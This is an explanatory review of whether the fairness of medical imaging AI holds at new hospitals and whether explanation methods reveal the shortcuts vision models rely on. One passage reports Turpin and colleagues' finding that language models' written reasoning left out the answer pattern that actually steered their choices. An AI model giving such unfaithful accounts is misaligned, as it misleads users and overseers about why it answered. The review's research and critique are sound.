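Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the kind of error most likely to leave an ill patient untreated. For the three diseases, this is the false negative rate, the share of ill patients the model misses. For "no finding", it is the false positive rate, because a false positive there means calling an ill patient healthy. They compared patients aged 18–40 with those aged 80–100, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men. Models trained in the standard way had gaps on every task, as large as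 30 percentage points between the age groups.

They also measured how much each network had learned about its patients' demographics. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the patient's group from the features just before the final layer. They scored the probe by AUROC, where 0.5 again means guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease encoded age, race and sex strongly.

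Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations are what we would expect if the models used demographics as a shortcut, but they don't prove it. A model can encode a patient's sex without using it, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a change in training might reduce both the encoding and the gap for separate reasons.

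Some of the training algorithms, including GroupDRO and DANN, were designed to shrink such gaps. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. On the Boston films, standard models that looked for an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients, and both methods could close it with little loss of overall accuracy. But on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

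### Accuracy transferred, but fairness often didn't

Models that performed better in Boston generally also performed better elsewhere, in line with the earlier "accuracy on the line" results. The fairness gap was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, a model's gap in Boston correlated almost perfectly with its gap elsewhere (0.98). For a collapsed lung, with race and sex combined, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five correlations were negative and three were between 0 and 0.5. So in half the cases, a developer who picked the model with the smallest gap in Boston would have had little reason to expect a small gap at another hospital.

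These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't measure how large the gaps became or how much accuracy every model lost when the setting changed.

In their preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) usually merged the five outside collections into one for testing. Going by the image counts and age shares they list, the larger Maryland collection supplied about two-fifths of the films of patients aged 18–40 but under 2% of the films of those over 80. An age gap in the merged data could therefore partly be a difference between hospitals.

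### Where a new gap comes from

The preprint also breaks a gap at a new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a "no finding" model on the Californian films. Its false positive rate, the share of ill patients it called healthy, differed by only 0.1 points between women and men, which could easily be chance. On the Boston films, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The model would have correctly passed a fairness test in California. Such unequal changes contributed significantly to the gaps across the tasks and attributes they examined, so they consider reducing these changes as important as reducing the original gap.

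The equation holds for any two hospitals and any model, so it can show which group lost most but not why. The women's films may have differed more between the two hospitals than the men's did, or the women may have had different illnesses, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Jessica Schrouff and colleagues at Google tested which parts of the data had changed between settings to find out why fairness failed to transfer. Their model chose between 26 skin conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on other US cases and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was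 1.05 points on the US cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

Their tests start from a simple causal graph in which age and sex influence a patient's skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable, they asked whether it differed between the countries after accounting for the variables that influence it. The Colombian patients, for instance, were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Conditions that are common in old age would therefore be more frequent in Colombia even if the risk at every age were the same. To remove this effect, the researchers weighted the cases so that both countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly.

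They then balanced the cases by condition as well, used a model trained on the US cases to summarise each photograph, and found that the photographs also differed. Since patients, conditions and images had all changed, none of the assumptions that would guarantee that the fairness measures they considered carry over were met. For equalised odds, for example, the guarantee requires that people of the same age, sex and condition produce the same kinds of photograph in both countries.

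The method can detect that the conditions and the photographs changed, but it doesn't measure how much either contributed to the extra 12 points. With a small sample, it can miss a real change, so a negative result doesn't prove stability. The tests also depend on the assumed graph and need diagnosed cases from the new place.

A second case from Schrouff and colleagues used hospital records instead of images. Their model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, and its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups. They adjusted its outputs to equalise error rates across those groups, which cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in the general units that supplied the training data. In specialist heart units, the same adjustment made the model less fair. The equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points.

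### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

If the fairness gap in Boston is a poor guide, another measurement from Boston might be a better one. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model. They first discarded models whose overall AUROC was clearly below that of the best standard model. Each rule then picked one of the remaining models using Boston data alone, and the researchers measured that model's fairness gap in 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. They compared the results with those of an "oracle" that uses the outside data to pick the fairest model.

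Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group, as measured by the probe's accuracy, came closer to the oracle on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which also works by removing group information, did best among the six training algorithms.

The preprint gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, which overstates the evidence. With 42 results on each side, the statistical test can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the calculation presumably treated 1,000 random resamplings of the same results as separate observations. All 42 combinations also start from a single training hospital. The finding is a good reason to try the rule, but it isn't settled.

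### When removal creates new bias

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (September 2026) dispute the reasoning behind such rules. They argue that developers shouldn't aim for a model that encodes no demographic information, because some of that information is associated with the disease.

Suppose that 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and that a perfect model flags exactly those patients. Its output reveals something about a patient's group, since a flagged patient is more likely to belong to A. If the features have to look the same in both groups overall, the model must flag the same share of each, say 30%. It then misses at least a quarter of the ill patients in A and wrongly flags at least one in eight of the healthy patients in B. In general, whatever share it flags,

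error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference between the two disease rates

which is 20 points here. Removing the information has produced demographic parity and destroyed equalised odds.

A less drastic alternative is to make the features look the same across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model can then flag more people in the group with more disease, and its true and false positive rates are equal across the groups. These rates also stay equal if the disease becomes more common in one group, as we would expect from Makar and D'Amour's theorem. But if the ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the model has to remove that difference from its features. And when disease rates differ, the same score generally can't mean the same risk in both groups.

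Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on the Californian X-rays, after dropping half of the women with the condition from the dataset to create a difference in disease rates. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Condition and training | AUROC for the disease | Probe's AUROC for sex | Equalised-odds gap | Gap in the share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, standard | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 | 8 |
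| Fluid in the lungs, removal overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 | 16 |
| Fluid in the lungs, removal within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 | 13 |
| Enlarged heart, standard | 0.85 | 0.98 | 9 | 9 |
| Enlarged heart, removal overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 | 17 |
| Enlarged heart, removal within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1 | 15 |

New bias did appear after overall removal. The difference in alarm reliability between women and men roughly doubled, and calibration also diverged between the sexes. But the equalised-odds gap halved on both X-ray tasks, although the argument above implies that overall removal should widen it. The gap did grow in four of the five tabular datasets they tested, in one case from 5 points to 31. They point out that no method removed the information completely, and suggest that earlier studies found benefits because they too removed it only partly.

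That would reconcile the two studies fairly well. Yang and colleagues favoured models that encoded less than others, not models that encoded nothing, and Parikh and colleagues accept that standard models encode more than they need. By a rough calculation, if a model's features contained only the correct diagnosis, and the disease rates were 40% and 20% as above, a probe could reach an AUROC of at most 0.60. The standard X-ray models reached 0.98. Some of the extra information may be useful, since a disease can look different in women and men, and Yang and colleagues also note that sex can be a cause of disease, as in breast cancer. Parikh and colleagues recommend limiting the encoding to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair, though finding that amount is hard.

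Their experiments changed the disease rates by leaving out records, so every film still came from the same source rather than a new hospital. In dermatology, Schrouff and colleagues found that the photographs had changed as well, and equal error rates are not guaranteed to hold when that happens. The only direct comparison at new hospitals is evidence against the theory. Yang and colleagues' six algorithms included a version of DANN that removes group information within each diagnosis, but plain DANN had the lowest average gap. This could be because the modified version also failed to remove all the group information, or because real hospitals differ in much more than disease rates.

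Developers can also add images instead of removing information. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on labelled and unlabelled medical images. They used it to produce equal numbers of synthetic images for each group, keeping the original frequency of each disease, and then trained a classifier on both real and synthetic images. For chest X-rays, they trained on the Californian collection and tested on one from Maryland. Diagnostic performance on the Maryland images improved by 5.2% and the fairness gap shrank by 44.6%. For skin images from new settings, the gap became 7.5 times smaller and the model also caught more high-risk cases.

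Accuracy and fairness improved together at a new hospital, as the common-cause view predicts. This isn't a clean test of that view, because the model may have learned more about rare groups from the synthetic images without losing any shortcut.

### Multimodal models

Recent work on multimodal models has so far measured their fairness within particular collections more than whether that fairness transfers. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on diabetic eye disease and signs of glaucoma, using retinal photographs from ten collections. Only three had the information needed to compare age and sex groups. The table gives averages over the tasks; a higher fairness score means smaller differences between groups.

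| Type of model | AUROC | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| General vision networks, with a simple classifier trained on their features | 0.828 | 0.899 |
| General models that match images with text, without further training | 0.549 | 0.934 |
| General multimodal models, answering yes or no | 0.658 | 0.950 |
| Medical multimodal models, answering yes or no | 0.803 | 0.939 |

The general multimodal models have the best fairness score but are poor at diagnosis. The models that match images with text do little better than guessing, but they also score well on fairness because a model that guesses is about equally bad for everyone. The medical models, all variants of Google's MedGemma, are more encouraging because they do well on both fairness and diagnosis.

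Restrepo and colleagues also fine-tuned multimodal models on two of the collections and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning improved results on the collection used for training, but its effect on the others was uneven, especially for calibration. All the multimodal models were open, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The main measures rely on the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer, which a closed service may not provide.

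Multimodal models can also pick up demographics from text, because the notes that accompany retinal images often state a patient's age, race and sex. A model that learns to match images with notes therefore learns to link images to demographics too. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) tried to break this link by having a language model rewrite each note without these details, or with random ones, and training their glaucoma model to treat all versions alike. They also trained the part of the model that processes images to hide the patient's group, much as DANN does. They report that the fairness advantage persisted on a second collection with a different type of retinal image, but that collection is private, so outsiders can't easily check this claim.

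### What researchers check and what hospitals can check

Most studies don't test whether fairness carries over to a new setting. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views of a fetus. Only 27 (35%) tested the model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 (14%) compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. So at most 14% of the studies measured fairness at a new centre, and probably fewer did.

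The review covers one narrow task and includes only studies that reported an explanation method or a measure of uncertainty, so these percentages may not hold for medical imaging as a whole. But they do not clearly conflict with an earlier estimate, cited by Ktena and colleagues, that only 24% of published healthcare studies tested their algorithms on outside patients or compared the results with those of experts.

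A hospital that buys a model often doesn't know which group each patient belongs to. Even Yang and colleagues had information on race for only two of the six X-ray collections they used, and in both cases it came from a separate source. Without group labels, a hospital can't measure a gap between groups or apply Chen and colleagues' bounds.

Confirmed diagnoses are scarce too. On the Boston films, a 3.2-point gap opened between women and men. If the two error rates were 20% and 23.2%, a hospital would need about 2,600 ill patients of each sex, with reliable diagnoses, for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, according to the sample-size formula for fairness audits. A small hospital could use the model for years before it had enough cases.

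If the hospital finds a gap but can only query the model, it can't use most of the remedies. DANN and synthetic images both involve retraining the model, and choosing the model that encodes least requires access to the internal features of several models. If the vendor provides scores, the hospital can set a different threshold for each group, but it needs local diagnoses to set the thresholds and has to know every patient's group at the time of the decision.

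When group labels are missing, images can be grouped by appearance instead. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered training images this way and trained models to do equally well on every cluster. With the best of the six fairness methods they tried, the average AUROC gap between demographic groups was 0.067 using clusters, compared with 0.082 using the real group labels. Using clusters also improved four of the other methods but made one worse.

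They prove that protecting the worst cluster also protects every demographic group, but the proof assumes that each group consists of whole clusters. In their own skin images, every cluster contained both men and women, so the proof doesn't apply to sex in that data. They also tested on held-out images from the same collections rather than on images from new sites. They needed the demographic labels to check whether the method had worked.

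Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the X-ray study, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models thoroughly on their own data, and to train their own models when they have enough of it, according to MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. Under the process that Yang and colleagues described in 2023, a device's maker assesses how well it works and isn't required to have it tested on data from another source. The first fairness test in a new setting may therefore be the hospital's own, if it has the labels and patients needed to run one.

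## Experiments that test whether explanations reveal what a vision model relies on

A hospital that finds a fairness gap in its own data knows which patients the model performs poorly for, but not which feature of the images is responsible. Explanation methods offer a way to find out, but they are hard to check because nobody knows which features an ordinary network relies on. Researchers therefore create cases where they do know, either by destroying what a network has learned or by planting a shortcut in its training images, and test whether the explanations change accordingly.

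### Gradient maps, masks and named concepts

A gradient map shows how much the score S for a label would change if each pixel x changed slightly:

map = ∂S/∂x

For a model with two inputs and the score 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map is simply (3, 0.5). In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image and often looks like scattered noise, so several variants exist. SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels A_k each respond to some pattern over a coarse grid of positions. It averages the gradient over the positions in each channel to get a weight α_k, and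 computes

map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

All of these need internal access.

Masking methods need only query access, provided the system returns scores. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the scores that the model gives while a patch is visible:

importance(patch) = (1 / (N × p)) × Σ score under mask i × visible_i(patch)

N is the number of masks, p is the average share of the image that they leave visible, and visible_i is 1 if mask i shows the patch and 0 if it hides it. Suppose a chest film has four patches, one with the shadow of a disease, one with a scanner's mark and two with nothing of interest. The model's score is 0.1, plus 0.2 if the shadow is visible and 0.6 if the mark is. Six possible masks leave two patches visible. The mark appears in three of them, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, so its importance is 0.77. The shadow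 gets 0.50 and each empty patch 0.37. The empty patches don't get zero because they sometimes appear together with the mark, so only the differences between patches are meaningful.

Concept methods use words that people already know. In TCAV, a user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. The result is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. This again needs internal access. A concept bottleneck model (Koh and colleagues, 2020) has the concepts built in:

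concepts = g(image), then diagnosis = f(concepts)

On a knee X-ray, for instance, the first stage might score bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the second would grade the arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that score and see whether the grade changes.

### Maps that barely changed when the weights were random

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any explanation of a trained network should pass. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so a map that looks the same for it as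 for a network trained on the correct labels can't be explaining that connection.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomised. The paper first described Guided Backpropagation as completely unaffected, but a correction on the project's code page, *sanity checks saliency*, limits this claim to the higher layers. Randomising the lower layers does distort the map.

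After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. They got similar-looking pictures from an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. They also showed that edges appear in the gradient of a simple one-layer network because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is different at an edge than in a uniform area. A radiologist could easily mistake the outline of a bone for evidence that the network had relied on the bone.

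*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. It describes tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a shape and a digit, but only one determines the label, so a good map should highlight that one. Guided Backpropagation did this as well as the plain gradient, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. A method that fails the 2018 test can therefore still be useful for some tasks.

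*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomization test to a transformer designed so that people can see how much each image patch contributed. Randomizing the weights produced maps that correlated only weakly with the originals, so the maps do depend on what the network learned. But a map could pass this test and still point to the wrong region.

Transformers have also encouraged people to treat attention as an explanation. Attention weights determine how much information each image patch receives from the others, and they are easy to map. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on text models in which researchers shifted attention to quite different words with almost no change in the prediction. For images, a common way of combining attention across layers ignores the other routes that information takes through the network, and produces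 much the same map whichever label is being explained. A better method also traces relevance back through those routes, and can highlight one of two animals in a photograph depending on the label.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

The randomisation tests can rule a method out, but they don't show whether it would find a real fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the tag marked children before puberty.

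They first tested whether each network relied on the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the class linked to the shortcut. They classed a network as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for two random images and above about 0.75 for images that look very alike.

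| Similarity to an ideal map of the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, clean network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, network that relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, clean network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

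All four methods highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. For dogs, the clean network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it, at least without a clean network for comparison, which a hospital wouldn't have.

These figures also depend on the inspector looking at images that contain the tag. Someone who doesn't suspect it might look only at images without it, where no map can point to it. The researchers compared the two networks' maps on those images too. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.37, so the maps differed, but not in a way that would suggest a hospital tag. For Guided Backpropagation, which showed a known tag most clearly, the similarity was 0.75, so the faulty network's maps looked almost normal. None of the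 methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

TCAV did better in that it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user named them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. But it too missed the blur, and it didn't flag the faulty network when the user tested only ordinary medical concepts. A third type of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, also required the user to choose an input with the suspected shortcut. In an accompanying user study, people who hadn't been told about the shortcuts didn't reliably reject the faulty models with any of the methods.

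*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. The two results can both be true, because a statistical comparison of the maps may separate faulty networks from clean ones even if the maps look unremarkable to a person. The comparison still needs examples of both kinds of network.

### COVID-19 X-rays: explanations together with outside tests

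Early in the pandemic, researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined such networks with explanation methods and tested them in new hospitals. Their accuracy fell there, and the explanations indicated that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease.

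The training data made this almost inevitable. Positive films were scarce, so developers collected them from different sources than the negative ones. If every positive film comes from one collection and every negative film from another, a network can score perfectly by recognising the collection. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding", according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he worked.

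A fall in accuracy on the outside test shows that something is wrong, but a different mix of patients could also have caused it. The explanations suggested a specific cause. They also mattered because an outside test can miss a shortcut. If the new hospital's films carry the same misleading feature, the network will do well there for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that good results on external data aren't enough to show that a network relies on disease. A summary of the journal version (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) still includes external validation among its recommendations, along with better training data and a better choice of what to predict.

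This success is consistent with the planted-shortcut experiments because the circumstances were different. The Seattle researchers already suspected the networks of using shortcuts because they knew how scarce the data were. They used explanations to follow up that suspicion, and Adebayo and colleagues found this use the most defensible.

A later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, shows that the maps can be ambiguous without further tests. On X-rays from Leeds that a network had correctly classified as positive, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, where doctors would look. The finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The study describes these only as possible shortcuts. That caution is reasonable because a map can highlight a tag that the network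 ignores. Digitally removing the wires from the X-rays and running the network again would test more directly whether it relies on them.

### Faithful maps, and what happens when the background changes

More recent work has tried to make maps more faithful and then use them to explain errors. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Their method, CCI, groups image patches that the network represents similarly into a few clusters, such as the animal, the water and the sky. It then blocks the network's attention to each cluster in turn and measures how far the match score falls. CCI uses the same idea as RISE, but it hides information inside the network instead of painting over pixels, so it needs access to the network's internals.

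The deletion test, a standard test of faithfulness, gradually replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with random noise. If the map is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blank canvas and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make accuracy rise quickly. The area under each accuracy curve summarises the result. The figures below are for ImageNet photographs, using the correct label as the text.

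| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Grad-ECLIP, the best earlier method on both tests | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI clearly outperforms the other methods, but the deletion test creates a distribution shift. After 100 steps, noise covers about half of the photograph, and few training images look like that. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore occur because the image is unusual, not because it has lost important evidence. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures, since all of them are tested with the same kind of noise. However, a method that selects one solid region damages the image differently from one that selects scattered dots. The scores also come from ordinary photographs, so they don't measure how faithful the maps are after a real change of setting.

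Agarwal and colleagues used the maps to sort CLIP's errors by whether its evidence lay mainly on the object or on the background. They attributed only 9.1% of its errors on ImageNet to the background. On the CounterAnimals benchmark, CLIP misclassified 32% of animals in usual surroundings and 47% of those in unusual ones, but the share of errors attributed to the background was similar, at 6% and 7%. Confusion between similar species was far more common. A fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds therefore does not prove that the model was relying on backgrounds, since the animals may also be smaller or in a different pose.

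However, changing the background directly had a large effect. The researchers used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, by more than 50 in some classes and hardly at all in others. The two findings are compatible because a model can rely on the background and still be right. For example, CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it, which doesn't cause an error until the background changes. The image editor may also have altered the objects or left traces that confused the model. Still, someone who explained only the errors on familiar images would have underestimated how much the background mattered.

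### Leaky concepts, internal features and written reasons

Concept bottleneck models first score a set of concepts, then make the diagnosis from those scores alone, but the scores can carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the score for "shadow present" is 0.91 on films that also have the scanner's mark and 0.87 on films that don't. A doctor would read both as "present", but the second stage of the model can infer the mark from the difference and use it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that concept scores can carry information about the label that the concepts themselves lack. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage prevents this kind of leakage. If accuracy then falls a lot, the model may have been using leaked information, or it may have been making legitimate use of uncertainty about the concept.

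Other researchers look for features that a network has formed, without starting from a predefined list. One approach breaks each set of activations down into a few active directions from a long learned dictionary. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the images that activate it most. The names can be wrong, and a feature that is present in the network doesn't necessarily affect its output. Similarly, the probes that detected patients' sex in chest X-ray models don't by themselves show that the models used it to make predictions.

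An intervention gives stronger evidence. If changing a feature inside the network changes the output as predicted, on images that were not used to find the feature, then the feature matters. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that did this with models that control robots, adding or altering internal directions to steer the robots' actions. The paper recommends that such tests also include random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance in any direction could alter the robot's actions.

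Multimodal models can also explain their answers in words, but the process that produces the explanation needn't match the one that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this with text models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the next question, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

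The same approach can be applied to images with only query access to the model. A tester can paste a misleading sticker on a photograph, as Mohammad and Younis did, and check whether a model that changes its answer mentions the sticker. The tester can also erase the detail the model gave as its reason and check whether the answer changes. Turpin and colleagues tested older models on text alone, so their results show that explanations can fail to reveal what a model relies on, but not how often this happens in current multimodal models.

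### Searching for groups of images where a model is weak

Another approach is to find the kinds of image on which the network fails, without changing the network. These kinds must be described in terms that people can act on. A list of misclassified photographs is of little use to a carmaker, but it can use a description such as "pedestrians in dark clothing who are partly hidden" to decide what data to collect.

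*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of attributes that experts consider relevant, such as age, clothing colour or whether something blocks the view. CLIP labels each test image with these attributes, and a search algorithm then looks for single attributes or pairs of attributes for which the tested model has an unusually high error rate. The search needs only the model's outputs and the correct answers, so an outsider with a labelled test set could run it on a closed system.

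CLIP makes mistakes, which can hide a weak group by mixing other images into it. To correct for this, the researchers check 60 images per attribute by hand and estimate how often each label is right. If the tested model's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, then

error in group = [e₁ × r₀ − e₀ × (1 − r₁)] / (r₁ + r₀ − 1)

Here e₁ is the tested model's error rate on images that CLIP puts in the group, and e₀ is its error rate on the rest. CLIP's labels are correct for a fraction r₁ of the first set and r₀ of the second. For example, suppose a model errs on 32% of the images that CLIP labels "hat" and 4% of the others, and that 60% of CLIP's "hat" labels and 98% of its "no hat" labels are correct. The corrected error rate for images with hats is then 51%.

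In their first experiment, a network had to recognise that 202,599 photographs of celebrities showed a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. The seven weakest groups that the search returned all involved hats, probably because the network was naming the hat instead of its wearer. The photographs have human labels, so the method's estimates could be checked. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. CLIP's labels alone gave 38%, and the correction raised this to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%.

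They then examined three networks that find pedestrians in street or railway scenes, leaving out people who occupied few pixels. One network missed about 5.7% of pedestrians overall, but 22% in a group that made up 14% of them. If that group grew to half of all pedestrians and the miss rates inside and outside it stayed the same, the overall miss rate would rise to about 12.5%. Finding a weak group in current data therefore helps predict how a network would perform under one kind of distribution shift, in which that group becomes more common.

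It can also reveal a fairness problem. Skin colour, clothing colour and obstruction appeared repeatedly among the weak groups of the two street-scene networks, as did age among those of the railway network. The details deserve caution because some of CLIP's labels were unreliable. Only 55% of the pedestrians it labelled as dark-skinned in one of the street collections were labelled correctly, and only 42% of those it labelled as young in the railway collection. The correction depends heavily on these percentages, and it assumes that whatever makes a person hard for CLIP to describe doesn't also make them hard for the tested network to detect. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption sometimes fails.

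The method can find weaknesses only along dimensions that someone has listed. Rival methods cluster images by how a network represents them and look for clusters with many errors, so they could in principle find new kinds of weakness. On the celebrity photographs, though, their top clusters overlapped little with the known weak groups and were hard to describe. One cluster contained 64% of the network's errors, making it too broad to suggest a remedy.

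### Warning signals inside a robot-control model

Weak groups show where a model tends to fail, but a robot needs a warning during the task. Mahato and Ren looked for such a warning in OpenVLA, a seven-billion-weight network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it in simulation on five tasks, with 100 attempts per condition. It succeeded 57 times with normal images and 17 times when a black rectangle covered part of every image.

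They recorded the activations in one layer at each step and trained a simple probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In the failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from the others with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. A competing method, which needed no access to the network's internals, measured how much the robot's movements varied when the image shifted slightly. It scored 0.50. Keser and colleagues' monitor for cars could detect that a street looked unfamiliar but was a poor guide to whether the network would make mistakes there. A probe trained on failures is meant to predict failure itself, which is a more useful target than unfamiliarity.

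The AUROC of 0.97 is too high, because the researchers trained and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may have learned to recognise particular attempts. When they applied the probe without retraining to images with camera shake, its AUROC fell to 0.69. This is still better than chance, so the probe didn't respond only to black rectangles, but it may have been responding to poor image quality in general. A third condition, altered colours, produced no failures in 100 attempts, so it couldn't test the probe. This is strange, because the model failed 43 times with normal images.

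The probe was also noisy, raising 3.3 warnings per attempt on runs with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, given how often the model failed anyway. Mahato and Ren had also set the threshold so that 95% of the scores on these runs fell below it, which guarantees some warnings. A higher threshold would reduce them but miss more failures. They present the signal as a candidate for further testing, not a working safety device. In exploratory runs they tried simple responses to a warning, such as repeating an action or aborting the attempt, but these didn't rescue the task. They didn't test a supervisor or a fallback procedure that could take over from the model.

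The probe's accuracy doesn't show that OpenVLA uses the information to choose its movements. An explanation would need to show this, but it hardly matters for a warning system as long as the signal appears reliably before failures.

### Interpretable by design, or tested by results?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its users won't know which. Heat maps also show only where the relevant pixels are, not what the network does with them. Rudin disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate and, for images, points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples from training.

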